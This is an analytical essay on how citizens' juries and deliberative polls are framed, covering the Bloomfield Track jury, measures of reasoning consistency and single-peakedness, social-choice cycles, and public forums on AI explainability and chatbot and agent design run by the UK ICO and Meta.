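The best-documented case is the Bloomfield Track jury, which met in January 2000. The track runs 30 kilometers through the Daintree rainforest to the Bloomfield River. An estimated 700 to 900 people live near the river in two isolated communities. Since the 1980s the track's supporters had appealed to those residents' right of access. Its opponents had shown pictures of bulldozers in pristine forest and warned that sediment from the road would damage coral reefs. Niemeyer and Blamey call this symbolic politics, in which organized groups win support with powerful images that stand in for a complicated issue.

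The 12 jurors had more freedom than most. They were asked only what they recommended for the track's future management, they wrote their own report, and two of the organizers looked up answers to their questions. Each juror also privately ranked five options before and after the event. The table, calculated from these rankings, shows how many jurors put each option first and each option's average rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

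| Option | First choices before | First choices after | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pave the track | 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Upgrade it for ordinary cars | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Stabilize the trouble spots | 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Close it | 2 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Seven jurors ranked closure last at the start and none did at the end. Two jurors who began with exactly opposite rankings finished with identical ones.

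The hearings undermined both campaigns' main symbols. Researchers had looked for damage to the reefs and found none. The argument about access weakened when jurors learned that the government was already paving an inland route and that residents used the track for shopping trips to towns in the south. One juror said locals took the coast road because it was "relaxing", which the juror did not consider a great reason to keep it open.

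The jury's report also went beyond the five options in the questionnaire. Seven jurors recommended closing the track in stages over 10 to 15 years, along with measures to make the region less isolated, such as a better road north. The other five wanted to keep it open with controls on vehicles and no upgrade, but agreed it should close if evidence of harm emerged. The public dispute had set access against the rainforest, but most jurors looked for ways to provide access without the track.

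Writing a joint report can hide disagreement among jurors. In their report, the 12 jurors said they all opposed any work to upgrade the surface, but two of them privately ranked stabilizing the trouble spots first. Perhaps those two didn't count that as an upgrade, or perhaps they gave way to the others over the wording.

### Comparing reasons with rankings

Niemeyer also wanted to know whether jurors' rankings matched their reasons. At three points he asked them to sort statements about the track by how much they agreed with them. One statement was that erosion was permanently damaging the reefs, and another was that nobody should develop World Heritage areas. In his doctoral thesis, the main source for Niemeyer and Blamey's report, he found that jurors' beliefs and values changed comparatively little, while their preferences among the options changed dramatically.

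Niemeyer concluded that most jurors had cared about the rainforest all along, and that the campaigns' symbols had kept them from connecting this concern to their choice. His later paper, *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011), extended the argument to a second mini-public. On this view, deliberation frees people to act on views they already hold by correcting distortions caused by deliberate manipulation or too much attention to emotive symbols.

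A later measure makes the idea more precise. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, compare every pair of participants. Let r be the correlation between the two people's sortings of the statements and q the correlation between their rankings of the options. The pair's inconsistency is

d = |r − q| / √2,

which is the pair's distance, on a graph of q against r, from the line where the two are equal.

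The two Bloomfield jurors who began with opposite rankings (q = −1) ended with identical ones (q = 1). If their sortings had correlated at .5 throughout, a figure invented for illustration, d would have fallen from 1.06 to .35. They would have agreed about a good deal from the start, but their initial rankings would not have reflected that agreement.

Niemeyer and colleagues combine these distances into a Deliberative Reason Index, which is higher when the distances are smaller. For the 66 pairs in the Bloomfield jury, the index rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49. Two people who disagree can also score well, if they disagree about the reasons as much as they do about the options.

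Niemeyer and colleagues measured how closely participants' agreement on the underlying considerations matched their agreement on policy preferences. This match rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In Uppsala Speaks, one of those forums, it rose substantially in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only repeated the survey. Early group-building activities made the biggest difference. Niemeyer and colleagues expected these to work best when members, rather than a facilitator, wrote the rules for the discussion. Letting members write the rules gives them modest control over the process and is much easier than reopening a remit.

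### Emancipation or persuasion

The jury's results can't show whether deliberation freed its 12 members from old frames or persuaded them to accept a new one. The jurors all heard the same witnesses and shared a bus, a program and a room, so for this purpose they count as a single observation.

Some evidence points to persuasion. The two most influential witnesses both warned of a long-term danger the jurors had not previously considered, that a series of small improvements to the track could bring more traffic and settlement. One, a local mayor, had protested against the road in the 1980s, and many jurors expected to distrust him. He surprised them by conceding that the claims of reef damage were weak, then argued from the consequences of poor planning. This may have been an honest argument that deserved to win, or he may have gained credibility by giving up a point he didn't need. The organizers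 had also told jurors to consider "long-term impacts" and "feasible alternatives", which became central to the case for closure.

Accidents may also have affected the jurors' views. Their bus ran late on the first day and turned back 10 kilometers short of the river, so they stopped on a steep stretch of road surrounded by rainforest and never saw the communities the road served. Two community groups refused to testify because they distrusted the process. Niemeyer and Blamey acknowledge that the unplanned stop strengthened the case for the forest and that a visit to the communities might have done the same for the road.

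However, the jurors didn't simply adopt the environmental campaign's frame. They rejected its best-known argument, five of them still preferred to keep the track open, and one who had put closure first moved it to second. The small changes in beliefs and values also favor Niemeyer's interpretation, though not decisively, because a juror who comes to believe one new thing, such as that the track will inevitably grow into a highway, could reverse her ranking of the options while leaving her responses to most of the statements unchanged.

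The index doesn't settle the matter either. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that the index could conceivably rise if participants unconsciously adopted a framework from the experts. They consider this unlikely when advocates from several sides speak, and report no sign that expert framing drove the increases. But suppose everyone on the panel about the rally accepts that the question is one of safety. Their reasons and rankings could then match closely, and the index would be high even if a briefing about rights would have led them to the opposite recommendation.

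A better test would use many juries on the same issue, with half visiting the communities and half stopping in the forest. Researchers could also check whether each juror's first sorting of the statements predicted her final ranking. The first sorting should predict it fairly well if deliberation releases existing views, but the beliefs she acquired during the event should predict it better if witnesses supply new ones.

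South Australia offers evidence that jurors can resist a sponsor. In 2016 its government asked a much larger citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the "opportunity" to store other countries' nuclear waste. About two-thirds answered that there were none, a response that the words "if any" had made legitimate. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) quotes a member who recalled that the jury grew more suspicious the harder the supporters of nuclear power pushed. This is the memory of one person who left deeply distrustful of the industry, but it suggests that people notice open advocacy and may react against it.

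### Control over the ballot, the agenda and the arguments

Ireland's parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a judge as chair to consider subjects including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017, after months of hearings, the members discussed the draft ballot paper and had it amended before they voted. In the final vote on the circumstances in which abortion should be lawful, 64% supported allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The following year, about 66% of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the ban.

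The Irish members changed the ballot after studying the law, medicine and ethics of abortion, so they could judge which distinctions it needed. Nobody also ran the vote with the original ballot, so we can't tell whether the changes affected the result. Amending a ballot is also a late correction, because the hearings have already followed the original agenda.

East Belgium gives citizens control much earlier. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community created a permanent Citizens' Council, whose 24 members serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects for separate assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, then monitors what politicians do with the recommendations. Parliament can suggest a subject, but the council decides. This makes it much harder for a government to limit assemblies to questions whose answers it expects to like.

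The council's members become organizers, like the residents who shaped the agenda in Colchester. An assembly needs its own power to revise the question if it thinks the council has misunderstood a problem.

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, citizens can influence the arguments about a ballot measure but not the measure itself. A panel of around 20 voters meets for several days to examine an upcoming measure. They question independent experts and the campaigns on both sides, then write a page of key findings and arguments for and against, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. Gastil and Knobloch assess the program's long-term effects in a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*.

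The Oregon panel cannot amend the measure, so it can't fix a proposal that addresses the wrong problem. But it can tell voters about consequences that neither campaign found useful to mention. Rival campaigns, like political parties, may offer different frames and still omit the same ones. The panel can pass a missing frame on to every voter who reads its page, but it can also pass on a misleading one and give it the authority of a group of ordinary citizens.

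### Putting rival definitions in view

In all these cases, the participants had to discover what was missing. Organizers can make this easier by starting with several definitions of the problem. Blue, drawing on a 2014 account by Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren, explains that a dominant frame is harmful because people take it for how things are rather than one choice among several. Groups may then drift into groupthink, dismiss options before examining them, or reach a consensus that some members never really shared.

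Blue distinguishes framing meant to persuade people from framing meant to help them deliberate. Someone who frames an issue to persuade starts with the desired conclusion and looks for the presentation most likely to produce it. Someone who frames it for deliberation presents several accounts of the issue, with the values behind each, and leaves participants to choose among them or combine them. The National Issues Forums, an American network, publishes discussion guides framed for deliberation.

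Barisione turns the idea into five steps:

1. Consult the widest possible range of people with different views of the topic, including experts, parties, unions and civil society groups.
2. Ask how each of them would define it.
3. Map the fundamentally different frames that emerge, of which there may be only two or three.
4. Invite speakers to the plenary sessions who represent each frame.
5. Involve them in writing the briefing, so that every frame is visible from the beginning.

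He also suggests that independent policy analysts or communication scholars attend the early sessions as "reframers" and encourage participants to think about the issue in other terms. This would help a group in which no one can spot the missing frame, though a forceful reframer could have as much influence as a partisan moderator.

The steps improve on a list of arguments for and against because they give each frame both a text and an advocate, but they are not easy to carry out. For the Bloomfield jury, a map of frames would surely have included the view of Wujal Wujal, the Indigenous community by the river. Its senior members did not testify, and a university lecturer in Aboriginal studies provided an Indigenous perspective instead. An outsider can describe a community's frame accurately but can't answer every question about it. People who distrust a process may also have good reason not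 to take part.

The most obvious drawback of adding frames is the time it takes. The Bloomfield jury spent two days on eight witness sessions, most lasting an hour. If organizers had added two frames with two sessions each, they would have needed another day or had to cut the existing sessions by a third. Barisione thinks that even too many frames would be better than one dominant frame. That is probably right if the aim is to avoid a biased result, but members who hear six accounts of a problem without time to compare them may fall back on the one they brought with them.

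When participants can change the question, sponsors give up some control and may get an answer they can't act on. Barisione sees sponsors' willingness to have their own view challenged as the first condition for reform. Niemeyer and colleagues found that, on complex issues, the prospect of directly affecting policy can worsen a group's reasoning unless the group has prepared well. Members who can set the agenda may start campaigning for it.

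Participants can also reframe an issue in ways that disadvantage other people. When Bloomfield jurors treated the coast road as a convenience, they redefined the needs of residents whose groups had stayed away. Those residents had some protection because the remit required jurors to address community access, and most jurors proposed other ways to provide it. If jurors had been completely free to change the question, they could have dropped that requirement.

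### Who chooses the frames

Every version of this remedy faces a regress. Someone must choose which frames the organizers offer, and if a separate committee does that, someone must choose the committee. Drawing its members by lot doesn't end the regress, because a random sample of people can miss some ways of seeing an issue. A view that one person in a thousand holds will usually be absent from a group of 24.

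The panel on water and climate in Alberta shows how much the choice of frames can matter even when organizers want variety. Its discussion guide put resilience to extreme weather under the justice frame, so a farmer who wanted larger reservoirs but had no interest in social inequality would have found no frame that fitted. Blue, who helped write the guide, acknowledges that the three frames were not the only possible ones and that people could combine them differently.

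*Deliberative Mini-publics as a Partial Antidote to Authoritarian Information Strategies* proposes that mini-publics counter manipulative regimes by using "non-exploitative" frames, which affirm people's dignity as free and equal citizens. This is a sensible standard for excluding some frames, such as those that treat a minority as vermin. But frames based on free speech and on public safety can both affirm everyone's dignity, so organizers can't use the standard to decide which of them to use or how much space to give each.

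A mini-public doesn't need a neutral starting point as long as different reasonable ones lead to similar results, so the regress need not be fatal. Organizers can test this. Suppose two teams with different politics each map the frames on an issue and write a briefing from their own map, and the organizers randomly assign discussion groups to the briefings. The briefing gap, B, would measure how much the choice of mapmaker matters. If it is large, the sponsor should publish both results so the public can see what the difference depends on.

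Even a B of zero would not rule out a frame that both teams had missed. Participants are the best check against such an omission, provided they can add a frame while there is still time to call a witness for it. An organizer could reserve a session halfway through for proposing frames and record every proposal, including those the majority rejected, because the members who made them may be the only people in the room who think the question is wrong.

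## Whether deliberation gives people a shared ordering of the options, and whose

Whoever defines an issue also influences how people compare the options. Two people who see the Klan rally as a conflict between free speech and safety may disagree about what the city should do, but they will probably agree that moving the rally out of the center is a compromise between allowing it and banning it. Some political scientists argue that this kind of agreement protects majority voting from cycles, in which every option loses to some other option, and they have found signs of such agreement in deliberative polls. But the definition of the issue can determine which option looks like the compromise, and therefore which one wins.

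### When majorities go in circles

Suppose 100 people rank three options for the rally: allow it in the center (A), move it to a suburban park (B), or ban it (C).

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (allow) | B (move) | C (ban) |
| 35 | B (move) | C (ban) | A (allow) |
| 25 | C (ban) | A (allow) | B (move) |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every option loses to another, so there is no majority winner (an option that no other beats head-to-head). The group's ranking is inconsistent even though each person's is consistent. This is called a majority cycle, and the French mathematician Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century.

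In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the city first votes between allowing the rally and moving it, allowing wins and then loses to banning. If it starts with moving against banning, moving wins and then loses to allowing. If it starts with banning against allowing, banning wins and then loses to moving.

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five modest conditions (List 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). The method must accept any combination of rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

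The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that such results undermine the idea that voting reveals the will of the people. He also saw that losing politicians can overturn a winner by introducing a new issue dimension, another consideration on which the options differ. Suppose the 25 supporters of a ban had originally ranked moving the rally above allowing it. Moving would then have beaten both other options. An advocate of allowing the rally persuades them that police can control a crowd better in the center than in a park, which gives them the ranking in the table. Allowing now beats moving by 65 to 35, although nobody's first choice has changed. Moving is no longer the winner, but neither is allowing, because a ban still beats it.

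With several dimensions, the opportunities for manipulation can be much greater. *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions* (2021) cites a "chaos" theorem showing that a sequence of majority votes can then lead to any outcome. But Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, reports that pluralist theorists considered voting cycles good for democracy.

### How a shared dimension produces a winner

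The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged from left to right in one order that fits everyone. People can have different favorites, but each person must like options less the further they lie to either side of her favorite.

If people are lined up by their favorite options, this makes the middle person's favorite the winner. Against any option to its left, she and everyone to her right prefer her favorite, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to its right. Her favorite therefore beats every other option, whatever the order of the votes.

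Discussion might bring people closer to this condition. Miller (1992) argued that it tends to produce single-peaked preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, developed the idea by pointing out that people who have to justify their preferences to others must appeal to reasons the others can share, which helps a group identify the dimensions that matter. The group can then agree on what the choice is about even if its members disagree on the answer, which List calls meta-agreement.

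*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the three steps of the process with an example about electricity. People first come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where each option falls on that trade-off. At the time of the research, coal was cheap but dirty, gas was cleaner but cost more, and wind was cleaner and more expensive still. Finally, each person chooses a favorite and ranks the others by their distance from it. An environmentalist would rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone worried about bills might do the reverse, but neither would rank gas last.

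### The dimension can pick the winner

Real groups seldom fit one order perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come. They find the order that fits the most people's rankings. If it fits m people out of n, the proximity to single-peakedness is

S = m / n.

With three options, an order fits everyone except those who rank its middle option last, since people whose preferences are single-peaked always put one of the two end options last. In the rally example, 25 people rank moving last, 35 rank allowing last and 40 rank a ban last. The order that fits best therefore has moving in the middle, and S is 75%. That figure sounds high, but S can't fall below

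2^(k−1) / k!

with k options and no ties, which is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five.

Suppose the 100 people now discuss the rally, focusing mainly on one of three subjects. Each subject leads one group to swap its second and last choices, while everyone else's ranking stays the same.

| Subject of the discussion | Who changes | New ranking | Order that fits everyone | Winner |
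|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech against safety | The 25 who prefer a ban | C, B, A | A–B–C | B (move) |
| Cost to the city | The 35 who prefer moving | B, A, C | B–A–C | A (allow) |
| Which neighborhood bears the disruption | The 40 who prefer allowing | A, C, B | A–C–B | C (ban) |

When participants discuss speech and safety, supporters of a ban come to see moving the rally as the second-best option. When they discuss cost, those who want to move the rally learn that a ban would probably bring an expensive lawsuit, so they rank the ban last. When they discuss the neighborhoods, those who want to allow the rally decide that pushing it onto a suburb would be worse than banning it.

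S rises from 75% to 100% in all three cases, and the cycle disappears. Yet each discussion produces a different winner, even though no one's first choice changes. If no option is the first choice of a majority, the option in the middle of the shared order wins, so the choice of dimension determines the result.

### Evidence from nine deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues, in which participants had ranked three or more options. Six polls were for Texas electric utilities. The others were the New Haven poll, an Australian poll before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and a 1996 British poll on the monarchy. The table gives S as a percentage.

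| Issue | Options | Lowest possible S without ties | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity policies (average of six polls) | 4 | 33 | 48 | 60 |
| Texas electricity goals (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 33 or 13 | 31 | 42 |
| New Haven revenue sharing | 4 | 33 | 52 | 80 |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 67 | 77 | 81 |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67 | 83 | 78 |
| British monarchy | 3 | 67 | 65 | 65 |

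S rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention (the electricity policies and revenue sharing) and by 12 on the electricity goals. On the three prominent issues in the bottom rows, it didn't rise on average. List and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because people have usually discussed prominent issues already and so have less to gain from a weekend of deliberation.

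That explanation doesn't work well for the British monarchy. Participants there started slightly below the minimum, which is possible because some ranked options as equal. They began with no shared order and gained none. The three prominent issues were the only ones outside the Texas and revenue-sharing rows, and each had just three options, which leaves less room for S to rise. Adjusting for the minimum preserves the difference in gains, but the prominent issues then start out only a little more structured than the obscure ones.

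Greater agreement on what to do doesn't explain the results either, because the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues. This supports the distinction between agreeing on the dimension and agreeing on what to do.

Part of the increase in Texas may reflect more people having a single first choice. In three of the polls on electricity policies, about 67% of participants had one before the event, compared with 97% afterward. If people without a single first choice count as fitting no order, as the study's verbal definition implies, S would rise when they chose one, even if nobody else changed. Among people who did have a first choice, the share who fit the best order would have fallen from about 59% to 54%. Forming a clear preference is useful, but people can do so without agreeing on a dimension. The same calculation shows a large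 increase on revenue sharing, from about 57% to 82%, and smaller ones on the electricity goals, so the rise in first choices can't account for the whole effect.

### Who came closest to a shared order

List and colleagues also split participants into halves by their scores on a factual quiz at the end. On the ten issues with enough quiz questions, S rose by an average of 15 points among the high scorers and 5 among the low scorers. S rose more among the high scorers on every issue. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 8 points among the high scorers and fell by 11 among the low scorers.

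The study treats this as evidence that participants learned and thought about the issues instead of just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. That is a reasonable reading, since copying a party's ranking doesn't require knowing much about power stations. However, the high scorers may also have absorbed more of the briefing, including any dimension it was built around, so the comparison doesn't rule out frame substitution.

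Riker accepted that discussion could give voters a common view of the political dimension and so prevent cycles, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that many important issues receive little attention, as electricity supply did in Texas. This answers Riker well, but these issues also have the fewest alternatives to the organizers' frame.

The polls also give no direct evidence that deliberation removes cycles, because every issue already had a majority winner before the event. Afterward, the winner was different on eight of the 13 issues. The order that fitted most people also changed on eight issues, including six where the winner changed.

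### When a new order comes with a new winner

In Australia, both the best-fitting order of the options and the majority winner changed. Before the event, a directly elected president was the majority winner and was in the middle of the order, between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen. Afterward, the appointed president was in the middle and was the majority winner. Neither change occurred among people who had answered the first survey but not taken part, or in a fresh national sample after the referendum, so the event probably caused both changes.

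The new dimension did not determine the winner here, although the case looks like the rally example. Of the 327 participants who had a first choice at the end, 209 favored the appointed president. An option with a majority of first choices wins whichever ordering people's rankings fit. To explain the result, we need to know why so many people changed their favorite, which S doesn't measure.

The Texas polls on goals come closer to the worked example. At the end of the poll for the utility CPL, 19 people put creating jobs first, 63 low cost, 73 environmental quality and 58 renewable energy. The ordering that fitted the most people changed during the event.

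| Best-fitting order | Goal of the person in the middle, using the final first choices |
|---|---|
| Before: cost, renewables, environment, jobs | Renewables |
| After: jobs, cost, environment, renewables | Environment |

Renewables won before the event, and environmental quality won afterward. The table suggests that renewables would have won again if people had still arranged the goals in the old order, even with the first choices they held at the end. The same calculation for the other two polls on goals also gives the earlier winner. This calculation is rough because it assumes that everyone fits the order, when only 33 to 58% did. The polls also don't show why people arranged the goals differently. But these cases suggest that what the rally example describes can happen in practice.

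### Is agreement on a dimension a coherent idea?

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked, but doubt that meta-agreement is a good explanation. They argue that meta-agreement requires far more agreement than its supporters suppose.

To disagree along a shared dimension, people must first agree on two opposed values. If everyone at a meeting about electricity cared only about cost and agreed on the prices, they would all rank the options identically. Some must care more about cost and others more about the environment. The ranking of the options by cost must also be the exact reverse of their ranking by environmental benefit. If wind became both the cleanest and the cheapest source, people on both sides would choose it, and the trade-off would no longer put the options in one order.

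People must also agree on the facts and on what the words mean. An environmentalist who believes that leaks make gas dirtier than coal may rank wind first, coal second and gas last. Her ranking doesn't fit the order coal–gas–wind, although she shares everyone else's view of what the decision is about. Words such as "equality" cause more trouble, because people who use them may have different ideas of a just society. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of mandatory maternity leave, which can look egalitarian or deeply unequal depending on what someone means by gender equality.

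They therefore object that meta-agreement restricts pluralism. It requires everyone to describe the choice in the same way, and it turns people who merely care about different things into opponents on a single scale. Its supporters present it as more tolerant than consensus because people can still rank the options differently, but consensus on a policy can require less agreement. Some feminists might support a ban on a particular abortion practice because they consider the practice unsafe, and opponents of abortion might support the same ban for their own reasons, without either group accepting the other's account of the issue.

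Even people who share a dimension may not have single-peaked preferences. Ottonelli and Porello discuss an example from the economist Jonathan Aldred, of someone who likes very short and very long hair but nothing in between. Similarly, a voter may want the city to build a whole tram line or none, because half a line would cost money and go nowhere useful. On a scale of how much track to build, she ranks the middle option last. Supporters of meta-agreement can reply that she is judging the options by value for money instead. That may be true, but if we find another dimension whenever someone doesn't fit, the theory can't be proved wrong.

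A stronger reply to the charge that meta-agreement demands too much is that List defines it as a matter of degree, and a group can avoid cycles without every member fitting the order. In New Haven, a fifth of participants still didn't fit the best order for revenue sharing at the end, but there was a majority winner. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer also suggested in 2006 that shared dimensions can be provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello answer that this isn't enough, because pluralism means that people can hold different views of the world at the same time, not just that everyone can change a shared view later.

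I think the objections refute the idea that a high S shows a meeting of minds, but do much less damage to the measure itself. S records only people's rankings, and Ottonelli and Porello point out that people can arrive at single-peaked rankings for different reasons. They also warn that if the organizers of a mini-public believe the group has settled on a dimension, they may treat someone whose ranking doesn't fit as confused or irrational, when she may be the only person to have noticed another consideration.

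### Later tests with simulated groups

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, tested the theory with computer simulations of rational deliberation. When participants could rank options as equal, discussion tended to move groups toward single-plateaued preferences, which allow people to have more than one favorite. In other simulations, where participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

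The simulations show that the benefit depends on people's willingness to change their minds. Supporters of the theory could easily overlook this if they studied only successful polls. The simulations don't measure how stubborn the members of a real mini-public are, or show where those members get the dimension along which they order the options. To find the source of that dimension, researchers need to look at what the organizers gave the members.

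### Where the shared order comes from

The largest increase in the nine polls, 29 points, was on revenue sharing in New Haven. The four options were full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and state requirements to share. List and colleagues note that the wording made these options matters of degree, which gave them a more natural order than most of the other sets of options. But the organizers chose that wording, and a list that also included cutting spending or changing how the state funds schools would have been harder to arrange on one scale.

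In the New Haven experiment, most of the increase came around the sessions on the topic, so the list alone didn't produce it. Participants may have worked out for themselves that the choice was about how far to compel towns to share, or they may have picked this up from the briefing or the panel. Similarly, readers of a pensions briefing that concentrates on costs can rank every option from cheapest to most expensive without asking what else is at stake.

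Deliberative polls calculate S across people from many small groups. If each group had invented its own dimension, this combined S would rise less than the S for each separate group. Suppose half the groups in the rally example discuss speech and safety, and the other half discuss cost. Every group reaches an S of 100%, but S for all the groups together is 87.5%. A large increase across a whole poll therefore suggests that the groups had something in common, though not necessarily the organizers' material.

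A higher S is evidence that participants share a frame, but it doesn't show that they chose it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups briefings built around different dimensions and finding the best-fitting order of the options for each group. If S rose equally in both groups but the orders differed, each briefing would have given its readers a coherent way to disagree, and the organizers would have decided which compromise was available to participants.

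Letting participants find their own dimension might produce a less orderly result. List discusses a challenge from the political theorist David van Mill, who argued that open discussion may leave people with preferences that still produce cycles, while rules strict enough to prevent this may restrict their freedom and equality. A mini-public that ends in a cycle has not necessarily failed, because its members may have found several considerations that matter and no single scale that accounts for them all. A government would learn more from a report explaining this than from a winner that depended on leaving most of those considerations out.

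## How organizers framed the choices in public forums on AI behavior

Regulators and companies have framed choices as trade-offs in several public forums on how AI systems should behave. Each option offers more of one value and less of another, which gives participants a shared ordering of the options before anyone speaks. Participants can say how much of one value they would give up for the other, but it is harder to say that the two values don't conflict or that nobody should build the system.

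### Accuracy against explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK body that upholds information rights, commissioned them with a research centre for patient safety. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the three automated systems that jurors compared:

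- *System A* explains its decisions fully but is less accurate than a human expert.
- *System B* gives a partial explanation and is as accurate as an expert.
- *System C* gives no explanation and is more accurate than an expert.

Jurors voted on which system to use in four scenarios. The table gives the votes of both juries combined.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
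| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation of AI decisions in all circumstances might not match what citizens want, and that the rules should differ between fields. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the findings in their guidance, which advises organizations to consider the context in which they use AI.

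The conclusion depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that the organizers built into the systems. They chose accuracy levels to give jurors clear and consistent choices, and these were not necessarily the levels of real systems. A juror who wanted a full explanation of a stroke diagnosis had to accept a system less accurate than a doctor. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the trade-off, and that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones. In those cases patients would lose little accuracy by having a right to an explanation, and the juries' votes are no reason to withhold it. Even in the kidney scenario, where 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that explained nothing, 13 said it was very or fairly important for people to receive an explanation.

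Each option on the ballot was also an automated system, so jurors could not vote to leave a decision to a person. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. One juror commented while voting that AI could not discern anything as abstract as someone's potential to reoffend. But each of the 36 votes in that scenario went to one of the three systems, so this juror must have chosen one anyway.

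Three independent overseers reviewed the scenarios, the witnesses' instructions and the questionnaires for bias toward either accuracy or explanation. Their review was a sensible check on the arguments, but it did not test the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

The three systems also fall in order, with B between A and C. If jurors preferred systems closer to their first choice, as the design encouraged, the eight who chose C in the criminal justice scenario would have preferred B to A. B would then have beaten A by 21 votes to 15, even though A received the most first choices. Van der Veer and colleagues interpreted the actual vote as emphasizing explanation, but a head-to-head vote might have favored B, the compromise.

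The comparison between fields has another weakness, because part of the difference in votes could come from the choice of witnesses. For the medical systems, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who spoke for the people such decisions affect. For the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems.

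The shared material didn't determine every result. The Manchester jurors gave each of the three recruitment systems six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. Both juries had the same documents and heard the same presentations, so the difference must come from the jurors, their discussions or chance.

### From principles for chatbots to the value of agents

In October 2023, Meta asked members of the public what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. It ran the forum with the Behavioural Insights Team and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated online for a weekend, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys. Participants discussed 38 proposals, with arguments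 for and against, and rated most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

The table gives the proposal in each country on which participants' average rating moved furthest relative to the control group's.

| Country | Proposal | Change among participants | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
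| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organizations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The German figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half comes from a fall in the control group. German participants and controls had also differed on 13 of 36 proposals, including this one, before the event. The shifts against using conversations without telling the user are more convincing. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%.

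Across 36 proposals and four countries, the change in participants' ratings differed significantly from the control group's in 30 of 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the weekend changed some opinions. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points in each country. But participants also heard about the technology's flaws, since the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

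Meta published the results. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them, and promised a similar forum in more countries. None of the announcement's main points committed Meta to a particular change in its chatbots. Before the results came out, Democracy Technologies had reported that Meta was still working out how best to use such input in its decisions.

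The next two forums concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering their questions. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in the follow-up. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives one of the two questions as "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" That wording assumes that agents should act on their own initiative and adapt to the user. Participants who preferred an agent that waits for instructions and remembers nothing could say so only by disputing the question. The other question, about how agents and users should interact, left more room for such views.

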